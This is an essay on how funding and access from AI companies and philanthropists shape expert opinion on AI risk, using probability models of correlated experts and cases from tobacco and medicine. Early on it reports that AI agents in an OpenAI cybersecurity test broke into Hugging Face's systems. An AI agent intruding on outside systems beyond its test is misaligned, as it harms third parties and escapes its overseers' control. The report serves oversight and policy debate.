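# Funding dependence and the independence of expert opinion on AI risk

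## Who the experts on AI risk are and who pays them

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes harms that people already suffer, such as fraud, biased decisions and disinformation. It also includes catastrophic risk, the risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers much or all of humanity. Governments that want to know how large these risks are have to ask people who understand the technology, and most of those people get their pay, computing power or research money from AI companies or a small number of philanthropic donors. The most important of these companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

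Funding has been linked to experts' conclusions in other fields. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that scientists with tobacco industry funding were less likely than others to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. AI is a messier case, because some critics say funding leads experts to play up the risks and others say it leads them to play the risks down.

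### A Senate hearing

On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Two months earlier, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported the testimony. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked for new laws and urged senators to consider strict liability (liability without proof of fault) where agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents, said that about 700 agents had taken part in the break-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, warned about companies putting AIs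 in charge of building more AIs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) said that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information". A senator could reasonably have concluded that a professor, a former lab researcher and a nonprofit researcher had each seen a serious problem and asked for action. Whether their agreement amounts to three independent opinions or one depends on information that a witness list leaves out.

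METR says it has received donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme built on the fortune of the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund lists a 2026 grant of $1,305,000 from Tallinn to the AI Futures Project. The two organisations therefore share a source of funding, though each also has others. In September 2025 the AI Futures Project reported having received about twice as much from private donors as from the fund, according to Manifund's *AI Futures Project*.

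The witnesses' evidence also overlapped, probably more than their funding did. Ohm is a law professor whose expertise is liability, so he has to rely on people who have examined agents for the facts about them. METR had examined them on OpenAI's terms. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said that OpenAI let METR investigate only one of several incidents and gave it six days on the premises. If that incident was unrepresentative, everyone who relied on METR's account would make the same mistake, even if none of them had taken any money.

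The testimony still has value. Kokotajlo had forecast the future of AI as part of a job at OpenAI, and he knew things that Ohm had no way of learning. Together, the three witnesses provide more than one independent piece of evidence but fewer than three, and the more correlated their errors are, the closer that number is to one.

### Five groups

University researchers are the largest group by far. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had written AI articles in the summer of 2024 and kept 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people in universities or research organisations. When asked for the single thing that most worried them about AI, 10.6% of respondents named malicious use, the most common answer, and 8.8% named misinformation. Existential risk, which the survey team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm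 from advanced AI, was the main worry for 3.4%. A separate category for alignment and control (whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control) accounted for 4.0%.

The 3.4% figure is easy to misuse. Only about 4% of the people invited ended up in the data, and mid-2024 is a long time ago in this field. More importantly, the question measures which risks researchers prioritize rather than how likely they think those risks are. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% can still name misinformation as the bigger worry because it is already happening. The survey does establish that the people who testify to legislatures are not a random sample of the people who publish on AI.

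A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation that ran it, AI Impacts, focuses on existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 2026 grants to AI Impacts from both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The objection has some force, but O'Donovan and colleagues also have a leaning, since they present their low figure as a "corrective" to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term risks.

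The other four groups are much smaller and far more prominent in the debate over catastrophic risk. Safety researchers inside frontier labs test their employers' models and look for ways to control them. Nonprofit researchers do similar work at outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, whose chief executive also testified at the September hearing. Government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Professional forecasters estimate when AI will gain particular abilities and how likely various disasters are.

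| Group | Main source of income | Equipment | Access to unreleased models and internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| University AI researchers | University salaries and public grants; for some, company grants or a second post at a company | University computers, donated cloud credits, models on public sale | Little, unless a company agrees |
| Safety researchers inside frontier labs | Salary and company shares | The employer's computers and models | The widest of any group, under confidentiality terms |
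| Nonprofit researchers | Philanthropic donations; a few also take company money | Purchased computing power, plus free model use from companies | By agreement with each company |
| Government institutes | Public budgets | Public budgets, plus model use that companies provide | In the United States, by company consent |
| Professional forecasters | Grants, private donations and client fees | Little needed | Published information, and what former lab staff know |

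The rows in the table overlap. The UK institute is one of METR's donors, and METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. The nonprofits also share philanthropic funders. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names both as principal supporters of FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit.

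Philanthropic funding can also come from AI companies, their founders or their shareholders. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for research on frontier models, pools money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with money from Tallinn and several foundations, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and looked set to become one of its bigger funders in 2026, according to rough estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* expects safety nonprofits to be among the recipients. METR refuses funding from AI companies, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts it from large labs.

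Dependence on AI companies for access may be the hardest kind to end. An organisation that loses a donor can look for another, but only OpenAI can let someone study an unreleased OpenAI model. Governments also depend on companies for access. The executive order that President Trump signed in 2026 on government access to frontier models set up a voluntary framework, Legis1 reported, and Democrats in Congress called that approach dangerously insufficient.

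### Dependence, conflict of interest and bias

Each row of the table describes a dependence, meaning that an expert's income, equipment, access or career relies on a party with a stake in the expert's conclusions. The stake need not be financial. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among Tallinn's stated priorities, and a grantee who came to think these measures pointless might reasonably worry about next year's grant.

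Dependence creates a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, such as money, could influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. METR uses a lot of free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure the use of their models. This creates a conflict of interest even if the tokens have never changed what METR published.

Bias is systematic error in one direction, as opposed to random error. Random errors can cancel out when forecasts are averaged, but an error that all the forecasters share remains. Detecting bias from funding requires comparing experts who have a funding tie with experts who don't, because a list of donors doesn't show whether the experts' judgments are skewed. In AI, experts without such ties are scarce.

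### What "independent" can mean

Two weeks before the Hugging Face hearing, Senator Bernie Sanders was due to host a private briefing on AI for senators, with no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. One of the three speakers was Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, called Cotra an "independent researcher". METR lists Cotra among its technical staff. The description isn't false, exactly, but people use the word "independent" for at least three properties, and an expert can have any of them without the others:

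- **Financial independence:** the expert has no financial tie to a party with a stake in the answer.
- **Statistical independence:** the expert's errors are unrelated to those of other experts, so that knowing one is wrong tells you nothing about whether another is.
- **Freedom to publish:** nobody with a stake can block, edit or punish what the expert says.

METR has a strong claim to financial independence from the labs. It takes no company money and refuses donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. It is largely free to publish, with some limits. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks in its offices and the use of internal tools, while keeping the right to require some redactions. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA,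 reported that Anthropic cannot veto a publication and can demand cuts only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. According to Syzov, METR may also tell the public whether it thinks a cut was justified.

METR's claim to independence is weakest on statistical independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these could not legally audit a client, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all, which goes further than the evidence. People who share a building can still disagree, and Painter's testimony did not help OpenAI, another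 company whose cooperation METR needs. But people who talk to the same colleagues and start from the same assumptions tend to miss the same things, even if they refuse company money.

A safety researcher at a frontier lab is not financially independent, because the lab pays them in salary and shares. They usually can't publish freely either, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists in the tech industry generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. But the researcher sees training runs and internal incidents that no outsider sees. If a senator has already heard from several outsiders who relied on the same public reports, the researcher may be the expert least likely to share their errors. That makes the researcher's view unusually informative if the employer allows an honest answer.

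Kokotajlo testified to leaving OpenAI after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and to "speak more freely". Resigning freed Kokotajlo from OpenAI's influence as an employer but also ended Kokotajlo's inside access to the company.

Academics on a university salary can lack freedom too. When outside academics worked with Meta on studies of its platforms, they needed the company's approval for every experimental design. The rapporteur who oversaw the project called this arrangement "independence by permission", a phrase that Bak-Coleman and colleagues adopt.

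### Two opposite accusations

One accusation is that company money leads experts to play down AI's dangers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this can happen without fraud. A company can leave awkward internal findings unpublished, release the flattering ones, and fund outside scientists whose sincere views already suit it. Their evidence mostly concerns social media companies, particularly Meta, so it supports the accusation against frontier labs only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because frontier labs also control the data and products that outsiders need to study.

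The opposite accusation is that money leads experts to exaggerate the dangers, and critics make it about both company and philanthropic money. In an Associated Press report carried in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators said the two labs' alarming rhetoric seemed meant to win public favour and to let the labs set the terms of their own safety protocols. Kokotajlo, who shares the alarm, took the suspicion seriously enough to offer senators a test. If the labs mean what they say about slowing down, their progress towards automated AI research will visibly slow.

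Bass (2026), a social media commentator, bluntly states the philanthropic version of the worry. Bass argues that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds a large block of Anthropic stock and funds the nonprofits and journalists who warn about AI, so that as Anthropic's value rises, more money goes toward those warnings. Parts of the post are overstated. Bass describes METR as being on Anthropic's payroll, which contradicts METR's account of its funding, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears among the supporters METR names, though its list is incomplete. The worry about concentration doesn't depend on those details. Coefficient Giving has conceded that philanthropic funding for AI safety is concentrated in its hands and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

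Other critics instead think the grantmaker Coefficient Giving muffles alarm about AI. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She said publicly that Coefficient Giving had refused to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Both accusations could be true of the same company, because they can concern different risks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial distraction", in which an industry pays for sound research on some other cause of harm, as Coca-Cola did with studies of sedentary lifestyles and obesity. An AI lab would be playing up one risk and playing down another if it emphasized a future catastrophe while neglecting research on fraud or bias in its current products.

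## What agreement is worth when experts share a source of support

If ten experts reach the same conclusion and any mistakes they make are unrelated, the conclusion is probably true, because ten matching mistakes would be a big coincidence. Experts who share a funder, an employer or a supply of company data can all be led to the same mistake by what they share, so their agreement is weaker evidence. It is still worth something, and a listener can work out roughly how much. This reasoning applies to every kind of AI risk, from fraud to human extinction.

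### The jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting large groups is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member votes independently with the same better-than-even chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, about 75% in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

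Competent experts tend to agree because they all respond to the truth, so their opinions can't be completely independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain in *Independent Opinions?* that the theorem instead needs votes to be independent once the truth is fixed. If the defendant is in fact innocent, learning that one juror voted "guilty" must not help you predict how the next juror voted.

This condition fails easily. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. Even if the jurors never speak to each other, they will tend to be too lenient on the same days, and adding more jurors won't help. The weather is a common cause of their opinions, and a shared funder or employer can be one too.

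Shared evidence can also lead experts to the same mistake, even when everyone reasons well. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, argue that in many expert panels the members respond to one body of evidence and have no independent access to the facts behind it. If a team of doctors relies on a single pregnancy test and the test gives a false negative, the whole team will be wrong.

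Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a revised theorem for such cases. They call a problem "hard" if the evidence or circumstances are so misleading that each person is more likely to be wrong than right, and "easy" otherwise. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy. Suppose 80% of problems are easy, and each member is right 60% of the time on easy problems and 40% of the time on hard ones. A single member is right 56% of the time, and a very large group is right about 80% of the time. Adding members can't raise the group's accuracy above 80%, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the hard problems. For AI risk, nobody knows what share of the questions is hard in this sense.

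Looking for experts with nothing in common would be a mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between independence and competence. People become competent partly by studying the same data and learning from one another, so someone who has done neither may be independent but not competent enough to be useful.

### Experts who repeat other experts

Experts can also be wrong together because some of them rely on the others. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. The test case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman uses probability theory to show why counting each follower as an extra vote would be a mistake.

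The strength of a piece of evidence for a claim is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a guru endorses a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the endorsement has a ratio of 4. To add a follower's endorsement, a listener multiplies by a second ratio, the probability that the follower agrees with the guru when the guru is right divided by the probability of agreement when the guru is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so this second ratio is 1 and the total stays at 4.

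Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time also contributes a ratio of 1, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An expert's agreement adds evidence only if the expert is more likely to agree with a colleague who is right than with one who is wrong. An expert who had run a separate experiment, or who had listened to the colleague's reasons and looked for flaws in them, would meet this condition. A small group of experts can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or formed their views more independently.

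Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that totally dependent opinions add nothing, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the greater number of experts. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, which is that bad meteorologists may be good judges of meteorologists. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record all repeat the forecast, their trust is a reason to think the forecaster is good. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to believe.

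Coady is right about the forecaster, but the example fits Goldman's arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If rain and dry weather are equally likely beforehand, a listener should give the forecast a 70% chance of being right. If a neighbour who repeats only good forecasters repeats this forecast, the chance rises to 90%. The neighbour knows nothing about weather but is more likely to repeat a correct forecast than a wrong one, and so passes Goldman's test.

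An endorsement of an AI risk expert is worth more when the endorser has judged the expert for themselves. If a researcher trusts a colleague's safety evaluation after reviewing the colleague's earlier work, that trust is some evidence that the evaluation is reliable. It adds much less if the researcher trusts the evaluation because the same grantmaker supports them both, since the grantmaker's judgement is then the only check anyone has made.

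In 2013, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady. As Barnett (2019) recounts in *Belief Dependence*, Lackey argues that even a belief that rests entirely on another person's word can add support if the believer relies on that person autonomously, by assessing the source's reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the claim with background knowledge. Lackey agrees that someone who uncritically repeats a source adds nothing, but argues that this is because such a person is irrational and so doesn't count as the experts' equal. On this view, no special rule about dependence is needed.

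Barnett defends the rule with the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies from Beth. Suppose each question has two possible answers and Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad copies blindly, their shared answer is 83% likely to be right, the same as Beth's alone. If Chad checks each answer and catches half of Beth's mistakes, an answer they agree on is 91% likely to be right. If Chad worked separately and were as accurate as Beth, an answer they agreed on would be 96% likely to be right. Lackey is therefore right that a careful follower adds support, but the follower in this example adds less than an independent expert would.

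On Barnett's account, the weight of agreement depends on whether a listener could have predicted it in advance, even if nobody copied anyone else. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, while one person uses its head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say the chicken is male and the one person says it is female, each answer is about equally likely. The millions may never have met, but they were certain to agree, so together they count as one opinion.

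The chicken example fits the funding problem better than the guru example does, because experts who share a donor don't usually copy one another. Suppose a donor supports only people who already expect a catastrophe. Anyone who knows this policy can predict that the grantees will say a catastrophe is likely, so agreement among a hundred of them is hardly better evidence than the opinion of one. The number of qualified applicants the donor turned away for thinking otherwise would be more informative. The same goes for a company that hires only people who aren't worried.

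### The effective number of experts

Most real cases fall somewhere between blind copying and full independence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for the simplest case, in which n experts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have the same correlation r:

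effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation r is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Each expert's error can be split into a part that the whole group shares and a part that is the expert's own. The shared part makes up a fraction r of the error variance, which measures how far estimates typically stray from the truth. Averaging the estimates of n experts divides the variance of the individual parts by n and leaves the shared part unchanged, so the average has r + (1 − r)/n times the error variance of a single expert. An average of m independent experts has 1/m times a single expert's error variance, and setting the two expressions equal gives the formula.

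With r = 0.2, 100 experts are worth about 4.8 independent ones. Adding another 900 from the same group raises that to just under 5, and adding more can never raise it past 5.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

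An outsider who is just as reliable, and whose errors are unrelated to the group's, adds the equivalent of one independent opinion. That is more than the original 100 could gain from any number of additional insiders, who together would add at most about 0.2.

The listener gets this benefit only by giving the outsider enough weight. In a plain average of all 101 opinions, the outsider gets less than 1% of the weight, and the effective number rises only from 4.8 to 4.9. To get the full benefit, the listener has to average the 100 insiders' opinions and then give the outsider's opinion about 17% of the final weight. A survey that counts every respondent equally, or a report that gives the outsider one line in a list of signatories, loses most of the information the outsider could add.

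The 0.2 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured r for experts on AI risk, and doing so would be hard because you can't observe an expert's error until you know the right answer. In other fields, researchers have measured the correlation between experts' judgements. Broomell and Budescu report an average of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its page sales. They cite figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

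These figures are correlations between judgements, and good judges agree partly because they are right. The formula needs the correlation between errors, which could be much lower, so these figures should not go straight into it. Still, the high figures are a reason not to assume that r is near zero among people who trained together and read the same papers.

Shared funding is also only one contributor to r. Two researchers with the same donor may also have had the same supervisor and used the same benchmarks. If those things already make their errors similar, replacing one researcher's donor might hardly change r. Giving some experts a different source of data would then add more to the value of their agreement than ending their company funding.

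### When the direction of the error is known

The formula covers experts who might be wrong together in either direction. If you don't know whether a group's shared error makes its estimates too high or too low, you can't correct for it and can only be less confident. This sets the upper limits in the table.

A shared bias does less harm when its direction is known. Suppose ten analysts estimate the losses from AI fraud, and all ten use company records that leave out customers who never complained, so their estimates are too low. A listener who learns that about a fifth of victims never complain can raise the estimates accordingly, and then it does no further harm that all ten analysts share the bias. A listener who knows only that some victims never complain should still raise the estimates, but can't know exactly how much. Asking more analysts won't reduce that uncertainty, because their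 estimates share the same error.

Expert testimony is often a warning or a reassurance, and the correction can then produce surprising results. In a hypothetical case, an unbiased expert warns of a danger with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. Another expert, who is under pressure to reassure people, warns with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. Either expert reassures if they don't warn. The last two columns of the table give the resulting estimate of the danger for a listener who started at 20%.

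| Expert | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Likelihood ratio of a reassurance | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 3 | 0.14 | 43% | 3% |
| Under pressure to reassure | 10 | 0.53 | 71% | 12% |

A warning from the pressured expert is much stronger evidence than one from the unbiased expert, because the pressured expert so rarely gives a false alarm. But their reassurance is much weaker evidence, since the listener would probably have heard it anyway. This is why people give extra weight to testimony against the speaker's own interest, such as an employee's warning about the employer's product.

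A warning given under pressure deserves extra credit only if the pressure stops a larger share of false warnings than of true ones. In the example, pressure cuts the rate of false warnings to a sixth of what it was, and the rate of true ones to a little over half. If it cut both in half, the ratio would stay at 3. If an employer silenced the staff with the best evidence while badly informed staff kept talking, a warning would be worth less than one from an unbiased expert.

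The listener can also be wrong about which way the expert is being pushed. Suppose the expert is under pressure to sound alarmed, and warns with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it is not. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. A listener who mistook it for testimony against interest would put the probability of danger at 71%, when it should be 25%.

Being unsure of the direction of the pressure is nearly as bad. A listener who thinks the expert is equally likely to be under pressure to reassure or to alarm should give the warning a ratio of about 1.9, compared with 3 for an unbiased expert. Critics of the AI labs disagree about the direction, so a listener has to work out what an expert's interest is before counting the expert's warning as testimony against interest.

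Selection causes another problem, because a listener has to know how many people could have warned as well as how many did. Suppose a company has twenty experts like the one under pressure to reassure, and they decide independently. Even if there is no danger, the chance that at least one of them warns is 64%. If the danger is real, it is practically certain. News that an unnamed insider has warned therefore has a ratio of about 1.6, far short of 10. Learning that the other nineteen had all offered reassurance would be strong evidence against the danger.

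### Is it a fallacy to look at the funder?

The reasoning above uses experts' income to decide how far to believe them, which can look like the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. For example, whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who paid the mathematician.

The objection is correct when the listener can check the whole argument. *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of a sprinkler that tends to run at night. Darkness is a reason to expect a slippery pavement, but once you know the sprinkler is on, you learn nothing more about the pavement from the time of day. Similarly, a funder can affect whether a conclusion is true only by affecting the evidence and reasoning behind it, so a listener who has examined all of that can ignore the funder.

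Few readers can check an expert's argument for themselves. Goldman separates "exoteric" statements, which a layperson can verify, from "esoteric" ones, which only specialists can, and suggests that a large part of most expert arguments is esoteric. Even other specialists may be unable to check a claim about how an unreleased AI model behaves, because the company decides who can test the model. People who can't check a claim have to decide how much to trust the speaker, and the speaker's interests are relevant to that decision. Goldman adds that information about interests is often among the easiest for a layperson to get.

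Concluding that a claim is false because of who funded it would be a fallacy. In the example of the pressured expert, a reassurance lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 12%, so it is still weak evidence of safety. A listener who takes an industry scientist's denial as proof of a cover-up is badly wrong.

A gap between the conclusions of company-sponsored research and other research also doesn't show how much to discount the company-sponsored work. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Readers should discount the company-sponsored findings if the companies distorted them, but the favourable conclusions deserve full weight if the companies simply sponsored studies of more promising drugs.

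Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually overstate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. A layperson who asks another of them for a second opinion will hear the same overstatement.

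## How funding changes a field's conclusions without anyone lying

A sponsor can shift a field's conclusions without bribing anyone or faking data. In a selection effect, the sponsor supports people who already hold a convenient view, which changes the visible mix of opinion but no individual's view. In an influence effect, receiving money or employment changes what a person believes, studies or says. An expert who has a career because of selection can truthfully say that money never changed their mind. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from tobacco, medicine and food, where researchers have spent decades comparing sponsored work with other work.

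### The tobacco industry's research programme

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated magazine, published an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later, doctors showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes the industry's response, following the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The heads of the big US tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and decided to answer the science with more science. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. The committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research and questioned the rest.

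The sugar industry set up its own research foundation in 1943. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

Some of the research the tobacco committee supported was excellent. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies liked this work because it identified another cause of the disease. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) quotes an industry memo that described the aim as "doubt is our product". The industry also sent physicians a newsletter with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men".

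*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that a legal settlement dissolved the committee's successor and two other industry research bodies in 1998, and that a 2006 court ruling barred US tobacco companies from re-creating them. The methods described here are not specific to tobacco, though that does not establish whether AI companies behave like tobacco companies.

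### Six routes from money to conclusions

| Route | Type of effect | What goes in | What comes out | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing scientists | Selection | Grants to people whose methods or views already suit the sponsor | More papers, students and senior posts for those people | Funding statements, but no record of who was passed over |
| Steering topics | Selection or influence | Money for some questions and none for others | Sound answers to convenient questions | A lopsided list of grants |
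| Shaping study design | Mostly influence | The sponsor's choice of comparison, dose, measure or duration | Accurate answers to a favourable version of the question | Choices that the methods section states without the alternatives |
| Withholding results | Influence | Contracts and approval rights | Gaps in the published record | Regulators' files with no matching papers, or leaks |
| Promoting results | Selection | Mailings, speakers and conference slots | Some true findings become far better known than others | Unusual patterns of citation and publicity |
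| Motivated reasoning or gratitude | Influence | Past support, or hope of future support | Gentler interpretations of the same data | Conclusions that don't match the results |

Topic steering is selection if the sponsor funds people who already study the convenient question, as with Hueper, and influence if a scientist changes subject to get the grant. An outsider who sees only the finished paper can't tell which happened.

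Drug companies often control the studies they fund. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, estimates that 70–75% of the industry's spending on clinical trials goes to contract research firms rather than to independent researchers. Companies and their contractors usually design the trials, analyse the data and draft the papers, and the academics named as authors may contribute little. A company can pick a weak comparison drug, end a trial before side effects appear, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Researchers who compared the antidepressant trials submitted to regulators in the United States and Sweden with those in journals found that positive trials were much more likely to be published.

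Gratitude and hope are harder to detect because they may leave no document. At the National Academies workshop, Adrian Hernandez of Duke University described holding data from a large completed trial whose sponsor had lost interest. Another company might want the data one day, and a researcher might drift towards questions that would please it. A funding statement wouldn't reveal a sponsor who hasn't paid yet. There is better evidence that money affects doctors' decisions. Sismondo cites a systematic review linking drug company payments to what doctors prescribe, though prescribing a drug is different from judging evidence about it.

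### How choosing scientists changes a consensus

In the 1970s and 1980s, many cardiologists believed that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) describes how the belief spread. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group tested them by counting deaths. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became more regular. These trials took days or weeks, while trials that measured survival took years and cost far more.

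Drug companies funded the researchers who measured heartbeats, who published prolifically, wrote textbooks and joined government advisory panels. Their method became standard even among scientists without company money. When a researcher named Winkle found signs that the companies' drugs had deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled the contracts. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

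Holman and Bruner call this "industrial selection". To show that it can work without corrupting anyone, they simulated a community of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 45% of the time. The simulation runs as follows:

1. In each round, researchers test the treatment they currently think is better, between 50 and 100 times each, and share their results with colleagues. They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.
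2. Each researcher has a slightly different method, which may make either treatment look better or worse than it is.
3. A company pays for extra tests by anyone whose method flatters the worse treatment by more than a set margin.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, and the most productive researchers are the most likely to be copied.

Company money never directly changes anyone's beliefs or methods, but it makes the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger sums reduce the likelihood further. If all the researchers start with the same accurate method, the money has no effect, because the company can't select researchers who use a less accurate one.

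Here is a simpler example of the same process, with made-up numbers. Twenty laboratories measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Ten ask it single questions and find a rate of 2%, while the other ten hold long conversations with it and find a rate of 10%. Real users are split evenly between these two kinds of use, so the true rate is 6%. Each laboratory publishes one study a year until the chatbot's maker gives the single-question laboratories enough money to publish three a year each.

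| Situation | Single-question studies per year | Long-conversation studies per year | Average finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 10 | 10 | 6% |
| Company funds ten laboratories | 30 | 10 | 4% |
| The same, plus 20 public grants for the most productive laboratories | 50 | 10 | 3.3% |
| The same, plus 20 public grants that ignore company-funded output | 40 | 20 | 4.7% |
| A generation later, company still funds ten laboratories | 35 | 5 | 3% |
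| A generation later, company funding ends | 15 | 5 | 4% |

The last two rows assume that newcomers have replaced all twenty laboratory heads and learned the two methods in proportion to the number of company-era studies using each, without any public grants. Fifteen of the new heads therefore ask single questions. Ending the company's funding at that point doesn't bring the average back to 6%, because the people it helped train still run the laboratories.

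Rewarding productivity with public money makes the distortion worse. Holman and Bruner get the same result in their simulation, where a public funder that supports the most productive researchers favours those the company has already made productive. A public funder that disregards company-funded work when judging applicants improves the community's accuracy.

Comparing funded with unfunded studies can also understate the damage. In the first year of company funding, the funded laboratories report 2% and the unfunded ones 10%, a gap of 8 points. A generation later, half of the unfunded laboratories also use the company's favoured method, which brings the unfunded average down to 6%. The gap has halved to 4 points, even though the field as a whole is further from the truth. The heart drug researchers who adopted the standard method without company money would have narrowed the gap in the same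 way.

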